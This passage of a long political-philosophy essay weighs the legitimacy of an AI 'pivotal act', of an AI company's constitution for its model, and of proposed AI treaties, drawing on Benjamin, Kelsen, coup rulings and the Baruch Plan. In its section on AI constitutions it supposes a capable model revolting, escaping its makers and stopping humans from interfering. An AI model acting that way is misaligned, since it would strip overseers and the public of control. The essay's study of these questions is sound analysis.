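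Her reply on the commandment is convincing, but her reply on the police is only partly so, because some of her own examples count against Benjamin. British riots and wrongful convictions led to a law on police powers in 1984 and to a commission that reviews doubtful verdicts. These reforms came late, but they show that a democracy can sometimes discipline its police, a possibility that Honneth thought Benjamin had not imagined.

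The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben made the essay central to his theory. He takes from it the idea of "bare life", meaning human life that a sovereign may destroy without committing a crime, and combines it with Schmitt's account of the exception. An article on his work, *Stasis*, explains that he thought the revolutions of the twentieth century were bound to rebuild sovereign power because they never left the state of exception. He looks instead for a way to depose law without founding more of it. A critic on TELOSscope, the blog of Telos Press, objects that Agamben reads Schmitt's idea of the exception into Benjamin. If so, much of Agamben's pessimism about revolutions, which would apply equally to a pivotal act, may come from Schmitt rather than Benjamin.

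### Could a pivotal act destroy law without founding any?

A developer might say that it doesn't want to rule anyone and would only remove the means of building a dangerous AI. It might then claim to resemble Martel's goddess, who breaks the tablets and leaves.

Benjamin's definitions count against calling a pivotal act divine violence, because a pivotal act is by definition a means to a better future and divine violence is not a means to anything. He says that all violence used as a means either founds or preserves law, or loses any claim to be valid. A single night of burning chips would not destroy any law either. It would be closer to what he calls predatory violence, in which people simply take what they want.

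If the developer also stopped people from replacing the chips, it would be drawing a line that nobody may cross, and Benjamin regards the drawing of frontiers as the original form of all lawmaking violence. Even if a self-enforcing device drew the line and left people no choice about obeying, he would care more about whose power the line protects, which here would be the developer's.

The case would be worse if the developer kept secret how its device recognised forbidden chips, perhaps to stop people evading it. An engineer could then design a processor for medical scanners and learn of the rule only when the device destroyed the processor. Benjamin describes early law this way, as unmarked frontiers that people cross unknowingly. Publishing the rule would remove this injustice, though the developer would still have made the rule alone.

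The closest thing to a law-destroying act would be one that eliminated the developer's power along with the chips. Barten's friendly superintelligence, which warns the public and then switches itself off, comes fairly close, although it destroys nothing. If people then decided to ban dangerous AI, the ban would be their own law, enforced by police and penalties. They could also decide not to ban it, so the act might not be pivotal. Somebody has to maintain a lasting prohibition, and doing so means either founding law or preserving it.

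AI researchers could also strike. If they stopped work until their employers adopted certain safety rules, Benjamin would call it extortion, though most people would call it ordinary bargaining. If they left for good because they wanted no part in building such systems, he would call it non-violent. Neither kind of strike would give the researchers a veto over anyone else, which makes both far easier to defend than a pivotal act. But a strike would protect the world only if nobody was able and willing to replace them, which would require the agreement of a great many people in many countries.

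### A constitution for an AI model

*AI and Constitutive Power* (Naked Punch, 2026) applies Benjamin directly to AI. It discusses the constitution that the AI company Anthropic has written for its model Claude, a document of values and principles that the company trains the model to follow. The essay argues that such a constitution draws a frontier between the aims of humans and those of AI models, and guarantees human power. No earlier authority entitled Anthropic to impose the constitution, and the document cannot supply that authority itself, so any justification comes afterwards. The essay calls this an act of sovereign, lawmaking violence. It concludes that the arrangement is as fragile as any national constitution, because a sufficiently capable model might revolt, and it compares such a revolt to divine violence.

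The essay is right that a private company decided what values a widely used AI should have, without authorisation from the public or the model. Giving good reasons for the values, as Anthropic tries to do, does not settle who should have chosen them.

But the analogy fails in an important respect. A conqueror imposes law on people who already have plans and loyalties, and the violence lies in overriding them. Training helps to create the model's aims in the first place, so before it there may be nobody whose will the company could override. This is not certain, because developers usually start from a model that has already learned a great deal from human writing. If AI models turn out to have interests, shaping them without their consent could wrong them, though it would still be more like a bad upbringing than a conquest.

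Benjamin separates education from law. He says that education in its perfected form "stands outside the law", and he gives it as a present-day example of divine rather than mythic power. This suggests that forming a mind is a different activity from making laws for it. People who live under a law can understand it, think it unjust and break it, while successful training would leave the model with no wish to disobey. This is a different kind of control from law, and in some ways it may be more troubling.

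The comparison between an AI revolt and divine violence is weaker still. For Benjamin, divine violence makes no law and serves no further purpose. An AI that escaped its makers to pursue its own goals would be using violence as a means, and if it then stopped humans from interfering, it would be setting a boundary and so making law. Benjamin would class this with the mythic violence of Apollo and Artemis. Even if the revolt were divine violence, observers could not be sure of it.

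Shaping a model differs from ruling people mainly in who has to live with the result. Claude's constitution sets out how one company's product should behave. People who dislike it can use another model, or none, and governments can still pass laws that override it. Someone who carried out a pivotal act would rule people directly, including many who had never dealt with the company. The difference would shrink if the company used its model to carry out the act. The model would then use the values in its constitution to decide which chips to destroy and which exceptions to allow, so a document written to guide a product would in practice be part of the law for everyone.

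## Court rulings on successful coups

Derrida observed that the judges who assess a founding were usually trained under the order it created. Judges in several former British colonies have had the harder job of ruling on people who had just overthrown the constitution under which those judges were appointed, in one case only twenty days earlier. In some of the early rulings, courts considered only whether people obeyed the new rulers, but later courts also began to consider why they obeyed.

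### Kelsen's basic norm

The early rulings relied on Kelsen's basic norm. Kelsen thought lawyers have to presuppose this norm because a fact can never be the reason why somebody ought to do something. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he gives the example of a bandit who demands money. The bandit can enforce his demand, but his victim has no duty to pay because no higher rule authorises the demand.

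No higher enacted rule authorizes a country's first constitution, and a usurper may have written it. The basic norm is that people ought to behave as the constitution's makers ordained. Presupposing this norm only makes explicit what lawyers already assume when they speak of legal duties, and doesn't imply approval of the constitution.

Kelsen defines a revolution broadly, as any replacement of a constitution in a way that the constitution did not allow. A coup by a few ministers counts as much as a mass uprising. If the revolutionaries succeed, and people by and large behave as the new order requires, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm. If they fail, lawyers keep the old one and call the same acts treason. After a successful revolution, even laws whose wording stays the same, such as contract law, get their validity from the new constitution.

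Kelsen calls general obedience "efficacy", and insists that it is a condition of a legal order's validity but not the reason for it. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law* he compares efficacy to food, which a man needs to stay alive, though being alive is not the same as being fed. He also thought that disobedience had to be possible, because a rule telling people to do what they could not help doing would be meaningless.

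Kelsen's theory has the uncomfortable consequence that a bandit who takes over a country and keeps its inhabitants obedient may establish its first constitution, even though a bandit who robs one traveller makes no law. Kelsen could accept this because he was describing how lawyers think and did not claim that anyone has a moral duty to obey valid law.

### Courts that accepted success

On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza annulled Pakistan's constitution and declared martial law. The Supreme Court was about to hear the case of Dosso, a man from Baluchistan whom a council of elders had convicted of murder under a colonial frontier regulation. A lower court had ruled that the regulation violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. On 27 October Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, citing Kelsen, held that an abrupt political change outside the constitution's terms is a revolution, and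 that its validity depends on its efficacy. The annulment had therefore ended Dosso's constitutional right to equality.

That same night the army's commander, Ayub Khan, forced out Mirza, whose revolution the court had pronounced effective on its twentieth day. Munir's defenders could say that martial law itself survived, since Ayub had been running it for Mirza, but twenty days of quiet under an army shows very little about what a country accepts.

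In February 1966 Uganda's prime minister, Milton Obote, took over all the powers of government, and in April he had parliament approve a new constitution before its members had read it. Michael Matovu, a chief from the kingdom of Buganda whom the government was detaining under emergency regulations, asked the High Court to release him. Chief Justice Udo Udoma held that a "victorious revolution" had abolished the constitution of 1962. He wrote that the government was well established and had no rival, in a passage that the Court of Appeal of Fiji later discussed in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001). Obote's government had no rival partly because his troops had stormed the palace of Buganda's king, who fled to Britain.

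*Uganda v. Commissioner of Prisons, Ex parte Matovu* notes that the court also had an affidavit in which a foreign ministry official stated that other states had recognised the government. This is weak evidence, because states recognise whoever they need to deal with. In *Ghosts & the Law*, Oloka-Onyango (2015) argues that the ruling still haunts Ugandan law because lawyers associate it with the doctrine that judges should leave political questions alone.

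In the Seychelles, a taxpayer argued that he owed nothing under the decrees of a government that had seized power in June 1977. The Court of Appeal ruled against him in 1981. Its president, Sir Michael Hogan, thought the bloodless takeover had gone so smoothly that the regime was already lawful by 28 June, about three weeks after the coup. He added that most authorities agreed on the principle, whether they spoke of "success or submission, consent or acceptance, efficacy or obedience". These terms mean very different things. People who submit to a ruler may behave for years just like people who consent to one, until they get a chance to do something else.

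### Rhodesia and the rival in London

On 11 November 1965 Ian Smith's white-minority government in Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain and issued its own constitution. Britain declared the regime's acts void and relied on sanctions to bring it down, but the British governor asked the judges to carry on. Smith let them stay even after they successfully resisted a new oath of loyalty. He presumably wanted respectability, according to Hopton's *Grundnorm and Constitution* (1978).

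Daniel Madzimbamuto had been in detention since before the declaration. When the emergency under which he was held expired, the regime kept him in detention under an order that depended on its new constitution. His wife challenged the detention. In 1966 the High Court held that the constitution was unlawful but upheld the detention, because somebody had to keep order and Britain was not doing so.

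The appeal judges divided in January 1968. Chief Justice Beadle thought that Smith had destroyed the old basic norm but had not yet established a new one, since sanctions might still defeat him. In the meantime, Beadle held, the regime could do whatever its lawful predecessor could have done. Fieldsend rejected this view. He argued that a court created by a constitution cannot decide whether that constitution still exists, because without the constitution there would be no court. All the judges agreed that the detention orders in this case were invalid, since the minister had failed to reconsider each detainee's case. The regime then detained Madzimbamuto again, this time following the proper procedure.

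In July the Privy Council, the court in London that heard appeals from British territories, ruled against the regime. The Insider, a Zimbabwean news site, gives the vote as four to one. Lord Reid did not dispute the results in Pakistan and Uganda, where nobody was trying to bring the old government back. But Britain was trying to regain control of Rhodesia, and nobody could say whether it would succeed. Lord Reid reasoned that if Smith were already the lawful ruler, the legitimate government would be opposing the lawful ruler merely by asserting its own rights.

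By then the Rhodesian judges had stopped deferring to London. When the Queen reprieved three condemned Africans, the court held that the power of mercy now belonged to the regime, which hanged them on 6 March 1968. Fieldsend and a colleague resigned. Later that year, in *Ndhlovu*, Beadle found that he could now "predict with certainty" that sanctions would fail, and he accepted the new constitution as valid. In December 1979, after a long guerrilla war, a British governor took charge in Salisbury again.

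Beadle said that a judge who notes the death of a constitution is no more responsible for it than a judge who establishes that a murder has taken place. The comparison fails because a judge's finding plays no part in the murder, whereas a regime's courts are part of how it governs. The legal scholar Dias, whom Hopton quotes, wrote that the judges "kept cementing effectiveness layer by layer" until they could treat their own work as an objective fact.

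Hopton adds that the judges misread Kelsen. Legal scholars presuppose the basic norm after courts have accepted a constitution, so a court cannot use it to decide whether to accept one. Harris (1971), in *When and why does the Grundnorm Change?*, was more sympathetic. As Hopton reports his view, Kelsen's theory requires only a decision to read a set of laws as a consistent whole, which commits nobody to any values. That may be true of a scholar, but it is hard to believe of a judge whose reading sends a man back to his cell or to the gallows. But if Hopton is right that the choice is political, a conscientious judge still needs reasons for making it, and Kelsen does not provide any.

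### Acceptance or fear

Pakistan's judges reconsidered after another coup. When Ayub Khan lost control of the country in March 1969, he asked the army's new commander, Yahya Khan, to restore order. Under his own constitution, Ayub should have resigned to the Speaker of the National Assembly, who would have acted as president until an election within ninety days. Yahya instead declared martial law and abrogated the constitution. He fell from power in December 1971, after losing a war and half the country. Meanwhile, Asma Jilani, later famous as the human rights lawyer Asma Jahangir, was seeking the release of her father, whom the regime had detained.

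In the *Asma Jilani Case* (1972), the Supreme Court of Pakistan overruled *Dosso*. The judges held that Munir had mistaken a contested theory for settled law and wrongly used rules about when states recognise one another to decide who may govern within a state. Justice Yaqub Ali returned to Kelsen's own distinction between a condition of legal validity and the reason for it. Obedience might be necessary for valid law, but the law still had to come from a constitution, and no single man could give a society its constitution. A usurper's orders therefore remain illegal even while he silences the people and the courts.

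Yaqub Ali's best argument concerned Bangladesh, the former East Pakistan. Its government was effective and its people obeyed it, yet no court in Pakistan would call it lawful. This shows that judges do not in practice treat obedience as enough to make a government lawful. It also supports Fieldsend's view, since a court in Dhaka would have reached the opposite conclusion on the same facts.

The judgment came four months after Yahya's fall, too late to affect his rule. Yaqub Ali wanted usurpers tried for treason at the first opportunity, to deter others. But when General Zia-ul-Haq seized power in 1977, the same court upheld his coup as a necessity, expecting early elections. He held none until 1985. Munir and Mahmood (2019) identify several Pakistani rulings that supported unconstitutional regimes in this way "at the cost of democracy".

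In *Mitchell* (1985), Grenada's Court of Appeal gave the clearest statement of what a revolutionary government needs, besides obedience, to become lawful. Maurice Bishop had overthrown the government in 1979, suspended the constitution and set up new courts. In October 1983 members of his own movement killed him, and American and Caribbean troops invaded six days later. The people accused of his murder, including his former deputy, argued that the trial court could not try them because Bishop's revolution had created it illegally. The Court of Appeal therefore had to consider whether the revolutionary government had ever become lawful.

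Haynes, the court's president, set four conditions, which the Court of Appeal of Fiji later quoted in full. The government must be firmly established with no rival. The people must generally obey it. They must do so because they accept and support it, not from "tacit submission to coercion or fear of force". And the regime must not appear oppressive and undemocratic. Haynes feared that under a laxer test, ambitious officers would learn that they could become lawful rulers after a few years of governing by force. Support could come later, and an election or referendum could show it, but a witness's opinion that the regime was popular was not enough. Haynes found the proof insufficient, although one colleague thought the regime had become lawful.

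The trial went ahead anyway. *Kelsen in the 'Grenada Court'* explains that the judges held the court unconstitutional but valid for the time being, under the doctrine of necessity. In Haynes's version, this doctrine covers only what an emergency requires, cannot be used merely to strengthen the revolution, and lapses when the emergency ends. The doctrine resembles Schmitt's commissarial dictatorship, except that a court decides when the emergency is over.

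Judges in Lesotho found Haynes too strict. After a popular coup there in 1986, Chief Justice Cullinan put the burden of proof on the new regime, but he held that even grudging obedience would eventually count, though it would take longer to establish. Another coup replaced that regime in 1990, and the courts recognised its successor too. One appeal judge said that Haynes's extra conditions did not fit the facts of history. However, Haynes's third condition excludes only governments that never won their people over, so it allows for the many lawful governments that began badly.

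Fiji's judges had the fullest evidence. On 19 May 2000, George Speight and a group of armed men took the prime minister and much of his cabinet hostage in parliament. *Landmark and Limitations* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2019) recounts that ten days later the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, told the president that the constitution offered no way to resolve the crisis. Bainimarama then abrogated the constitution and later installed a civilian government. The hostages were freed in July, but the constitution was not restored. Chandrika Prasad, a citizen who had never held office under it, asked the courts to declare that it was still in force.

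Five appeal judges agreed with him on 1 March 2001. They held that necessity would have let Bainimarama do whatever it took to free the hostages and restore order, but not replace the constitution. They then considered whether his new order had succeeded anyway. The new government had to prove, to a high standard, that it was in control and that the population as a whole agreed to this. A rival government could count against it without having an army. The ousted government qualified as a rival because it claimed the support of 44 of the 71 members of the lower house and was willing to return.

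The government's witnesses, nearly all of them officials, testified that the administration was working normally. The judges gave this little weight, because a tax clerk or land registrar does much the same work under any regime. Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of affidavits, including statements from officers of thirteen organisations such as trade unions, religious bodies and the law society. Emergency rules restricted public meetings, so the absence of protests was not evidence of acceptance. The judges concluded that seven months of "passive compliance" was not acquiescence. At an election later that year, the party of the interim prime minister, Laisenia Qarase, won the most seats. The court may have underestimated his support, but he could not prove it without a contested election.

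### An actor nobody can resist

Some of these tests would be almost useless for a pivotal act.

| What courts looked for | Main cases | A developer nobody could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Firm control | All of them | Would have it on the first day |
| No rival | *Matovu*, *Madzimbamuto*, *Prasad* | Would have no armed rival, but might have peaceful ones |
| General obedience | All of them | Would get it whether or not people approved |
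| Acceptance, not fear | *Mitchell*, *Prasad* | Would be very hard to show |
| Time in power | Seychelles, *Prasad* | Would only have to wait |
| Elections | *Mitchell*, *Prasad* | Could hold them and ignore the result |
| Proof by the regime | Lesotho, *Prasad* | Would give it only if it chose to |

A court can learn something from obedience after an ordinary coup because a general, like Arendt's tyrant, needs helpers. If they all keep working for ten years, at least some of them probably accept him. But an observation supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If people would almost certainly obey a developer whether they accepted its rule or hated it, their obedience should leave a judge as unsure as before about whether they accept it.

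Kelsen might not even find a new legal order here. People in France or Kenya would still mostly obey French or Kenyan law, so those legal orders would remain valid. A statute that let companies build AI chips would have no effect, much as a fishing licence has none once the lake dries up. A device that nobody could disobey would add no norm of its own, by Kelsen's standard. Lawyers could instead describe the developer as the head of a worldwide order that leaves everything except AI to the states. People's behaviour would be consistent with either description.

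The test in *Prasad* would be harder for the developer to meet. Any parliament that still claimed the right to regulate AI within its borders would be a rival government on that subject, even if it could not enforce that claim. The doctrine of necessity, like Arendt's idea of justified violence, might excuse the first strike but not decades of control.

A court can apply such a test only while the ruler lets it. Fiji's interim government had asked for the appeal, and told the judges that if it lost it would try to bring back constitutional rule. Bainimarama led another coup in 2006, and on 9 April 2009 the same court held in *Qarase v Bainimarama* that his government was unlawful. The next day the president abrogated the constitution and dismissed every judge in the country. Usurpers often care about courts because they want loans, trade and diplomatic acceptance, so a developer that needed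 none of these would have little reason to appear in court.

### Can acceptance come later?

The courts that looked for acceptance assumed that it can make a usurper a lawful ruler. Philosophers have disagreed about whether it can also give him a right to rule.

David Hume argued in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that nearly all governments on record began in usurpation or conquest. If such a beginning permanently ruled out authority, hardly any government would have it. But he denied that people cure the defect by consenting later. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day cannot freely choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who supposedly consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

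Hume argued that people should obey government because society cannot survive without it, and that time and habit settle which government they should obey. This argument supports obeying a ban on dangerous AI that keeps everyone alive. But it gives the developer no special claim to obedience, because it would equally support any other body that had become established as the ban's enforcer.

Immanuel Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), denied that there is any right to revolution, but held that once a revolution has succeeded, people must obey the new order even though it began unlawfully. He reasoned that without a common authority, everyone is judge in their own case and nobody's rights are secure. Even a badly founded state ends that condition, and disobedience would bring it back. In Kant's view, a deposed king keeps his right to try to recover his throne, because the uprising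 against him was unjust, while his former subjects must obey the people who deposed him. Lord Reid thought this result impossible.

Kant's argument supports a developer who carries out a pivotal act less than it supports a colonel who leads a coup. It applies when the old authority has collapsed, but most countries would still have their courts and police after a pivotal act. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant also argued that once states have lawful constitutions of their own, others no longer have any right to force them under a wider one.

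In "Justification and Legitimacy" (1999), the American philosopher A. John Simmons distinguished a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if having it is better than having none. It is legitimate if it has a right to impose duties on particular people, which depends on its history with them and, for Simmons, requires their free consent. Even an excellent state has no such right over someone who never agreed to it. Simmons also rejected accounts, like Weber's, that base legitimacy on subjects' beliefs, since a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating them.

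By this standard almost no existing state is legitimate, as Simmons admits. Swedish rule is still much easier to defend than a veto that nobody can remove, because Swedes can vote out their government, organise against it and move abroad. These freedoms may not amount to consent, but they weaken any claim by the developer that it is in the same position as Sweden.

Bernard Williams set a weaker requirement than consent. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he argued that a state must first provide order and safety, and must also be able to offer each person it coerces a justification that makes sense to them. Their acceptance is normally good evidence that it does. But under what he called the critical theory principle, acceptance does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it.

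This goes further than Haynes, who excluded obedience motivated by fear. A regime that controls every school and newspaper may win sincere support from people who are not afraid of it. But every government shapes its citizens' beliefs to some extent, so the principle might disqualify all of them. Williams suggested asking whether people would keep a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. A Norwegian who learned that her school had taught her to value parliament could read its critics and would probably still value it. Someone who learned that the ruler had hidden every argument against him might well change her mind.

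The principle does not rule out all approval of a pivotal act. If the danger was real and anyone could check the evidence, people might approve because of the evidence rather than because of the developer's power. So it matters a great deal whether people other than the developer still hold the evidence.

### The survivors' gratitude

Defenders of a pivotal act can reply that the survivors would be grateful. Billions of them would otherwise have died, and it may seem perverse to tell them that their rescuer lacked authority.

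Their gratitude would be some evidence that the act was justified, but only if they had good reason to believe in the danger. A disaster that never happens leaves little evidence. People still argue about whether the repairs to computers before the year 2000 prevented chaos or wasted money, even though thousands of independent engineers worked on them. After a pivotal act, the developer might hold nearly all the evidence about what the rival AI would have done. Nobody could ask the people the act had killed whether it was justified.

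Even if the danger was certain and the gratitude fully deserved, gratitude would not create a duty to obey. In Plato's *Crito*, the laws of Athens tell Socrates that he owes them obedience because they raised and educated him. Simmons objected to such arguments that a benefactor does not get to decide what grateful people owe. They may owe thanks, or help when the benefactor is in trouble, but nothing about a benefit makes obedience the right repayment. British voters drew this distinction in July 1945. Many were deeply grateful to Churchill for his leadership in the war, but they voted his party out before the war had ended in Asia.

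A developer could answer that its continuing protection gives people a new reason for gratitude every day. But this is a reason to want somebody to keep providing the protection, and it would apply equally to an elected body that took over the same machines.

### What free acceptance would look like

Observers can usually learn whether people accept a government by watching what they do when they have alternatives. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, which was better evidence than any of its elections. Nobody could leave the territory of a worldwide ban, and a lack of resistance would be no more informative than obedience. In Fiji, unions and churches could still testify, and a foreign delegation found little public support for the regime. After a pivotal act, no delegation could come from outside the ban's reach, and any organisation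 that relied on the developer's AI for information would not be a fully independent witness.

A vote could still help, though a defeat that the ruler accepts would be more informative than a win. Uruguay's military rulers put a constitution to the voters in 1980, lost by about 57 percent to 43, and dropped it. In 1988 Chileans voted by about 56 percent to 44 against another term for General Pinochet, who left the presidency in 1990. When a ruler loses a vote and obeys it, observers can be fairly sure that people were free to say no. A "yes" convinces them only if they have some other reason to believe that the ruler would have accepted a "no". Bonaparte's voters in 1800 had no such reason. In Chile part of that assurance came from within the regime when, before Pinochet conceded, the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition had won. A developer that relied on machines might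 have no colleague who could do that.

The developer could create the assurance by giving up control before the vote. If another body held the means to end the ban, and would use them after a "no" vote, a "yes" would show real acceptance. But the developer's power would then no longer be irresistible, and voters might end the ban while the danger remained.

The other possibility is to look for acceptance before the act, while people can still refuse, as the American ratifying conventions could in 1788. Parliaments or voters could debate in advance what evidence would justify stopping a rival project by force, who might do it and for how long. Their approval would cover only the act they had discussed, and later generations could fairly say that nobody had asked them. But the developer's power could not have produced that approval, because the developer would not have had it yet.

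## The Baruch Plan and two proposed AI agreements

Governments have once before tried to agree on how to control a technology that could destroy them while only one of them had it. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, perhaps nine, and American guesses about when the Soviet Union would catch up ranged from about three years to twenty. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to hand its monopoly to an international authority, and the other governments could still refuse. Two recent plans for controlling AI also rely on agreement among powerful states. Such an agreement might avoid founding a new sovereign, or its members might found one together.

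### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. The Authority would spread the plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would alert the others, which would still have plants on theirs. The advisers relied on this warning and proposed no punishments.

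President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch added punishments to it. On 14 June he asked for "an international law with teeth in it" that would penalise any state that possessed a bomb, ran a dangerous plant without a licence or obstructed the authority. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

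Baruch's plan went well beyond the powers of the United Nations, which was less than a year old and could not punish any of its five permanent members because each could veto its own punishment. Under the plan, a majority of states could lawfully have ordered action against the Soviet Union or the United States.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. He refused to discuss weakening the veto. His government had reason to be suspicious, because the Americans could count on most of the commission's votes and the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August to build a bomb, so he might have rejected any plan. On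 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council still had to act on it, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. Talks continued until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch faced the difficulty Sieyès had noticed in 1789, when the French orders could not settle by voting how they should vote. The Soviet Union could veto the plan that would have removed its veto over punishments. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the advisers' work, thought the clause on punishment added nothing except a reason for the Soviets to refuse. If a great power built bombs in defiance of the treaty, the others could stop it only by going to war, whatever the voting rule was. Losing the veto still mattered to the Soviet government, because it would have made a war against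 the Soviet Union a lawful act of enforcement.

The United States accepted the refusal. It was the only country with atomic bombs for more than two years afterwards, but it did not use them to force the plan through.

### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the Soviet Union should have no such choice. In "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" (1946), he argued that only a world government with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons could prevent a nuclear war. He wanted the United States and Britain to invite the Soviet Union to help form one and, if it refused, to press it even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure it would give way while only the Americans had the bomb. In 1959, by then a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons, he told the BBC that he did not repent of this. He said that a war in which both sides had the bomb would be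 an utter disaster, and admitted that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to carry out the threat.

The argument closely resembles the one for a pivotal act, with the atomic bomb as the temporary lead. Russell expected a war sooner or later without a world government. Eighty years without nuclear war count against his prediction, but less than they seem to, because the world may have avoided one partly by luck. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or more.

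Russell's plan has a worse problem with consent. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, for much the same reason that courts won't enforce a contract signed at gunpoint. Russell could answer that the Soviets might have come to accept the arrangement. But the same threat would have been needed to keep them in it, and nobody could have distinguished their acceptance from fear.

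### A treaty run by two states

In November 2025 four members of MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives the full text of a possible treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. They concede that the political will for it does not exist yet, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

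The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times that many. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve in writing, and either could refuse. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

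The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it unavoidable, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. If that continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Under the treaty, they would instead interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Ordinary work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue.

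An Executive Council would govern all this, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would appoint the head of a technical body, who could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could admit new members. It could also invite other countries to join its debates and suggest amendments, but it could ignore their suggestions, and any amendment its members agreed on would take effect for everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also gives the Council the power to modify the agreement.

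If Kenya joined and the two powers rewrote the treaty a year later, Kenya would be bound by a version it had not consented to. The UN Charter also privileges a few states, since all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify an amendment, but so must two-thirds of the whole membership. The draft doesn't require this wider ratification. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not sign the treaty, but Scher and colleagues hope that it would declare itself bound, as it has with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

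They defend the small Council by saying that it reflects where AI development happens and can adapt quickly. Both points are true, but they show only that the arrangement might work, not why other countries should accept it as rightful.

### Who may use force

Article XII of the treaty covers "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them against any state or group, even one that has not joined the treaty, if there is "credible evidence" that the target is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to try.

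The member does not need permission from the Council or the UN. It judges the evidence itself and then acts, so any member may decide on the exception, which is an unusual answer to Schmitt's question of who decides. In practice, the decision would belong to the few members with the spies to find a hidden data centre and the missiles to destroy it.

The evidence need not show what the target was trying to do, because another article requires everyone to assume that unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. There is good reason to assume this, since nobody can predict what a large model will be able to do before training it. But if a hospital consortium in a country that never signed trained an oversized model to design drugs, the treaty would treat it as trying to build something that might kill everyone.

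Any use of force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in an emergency. The attacker must reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical", and may not annex territory or use the strike as a pretext for regime change. As soon as security permits, it must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews every action afterwards.

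The review is the weakest of these safeguards. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not require a member to recuse itself when the Council is judging that member's own strike. The United States or China could strike the other's AI projects without a vote and then probably block a finding against itself. Baruch, by contrast, wanted to stop great powers from vetoing their own punishment.

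The draft bases all this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies to armed attacks, and a training run is not one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Scher and colleagues cite more recent cases, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but the draft uses precedents only to show that states sometimes do such things. A treaty also cannot bind a country that has not agreed to it, so a non-member under attack could still call the strike aggression even if the members had promised one another not to.

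Still, Article XII is far better than a lone developer's secret plan to burn chips. People could read the rule in advance, parliaments could debate it, and an attacker that broke it would have to explain itself. Scher and colleagues also argue, probably rightly, that frightened states would use force with or without a treaty. If so, the article adds less violence than it seems to, and it prevents some.

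### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that had published a well-known forecast the year before, proposed a different deal in *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

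The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human minds and use those AIs to work on alignment. The pause cannot last indefinitely, because arms-control treaties tend to collapse and the missing 1.5 percent of chips might eventually be enough for a secret project.

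Other countries become what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He says including them is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since they could do little with AI by themselves. Most of humanity's part in the agreement therefore depends on the goodwill of two governments.

In one dispute in the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators do not. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the Americans accept it too. Under the scenario's general rule, a practice is banned everywhere when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe.

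*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that quotes this passage, objects that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan details how each power could destroy the other's computers while losing its own, but has no procedure for settling disagreements before it comes to that. The critique argues that agreements exist to keep bargaining narrower than a contest of strength. A reply from the scenario's side invites anyone with a better procedure to propose it, and says that even a loose arrangement, with research in the open, would be better than the present situation.

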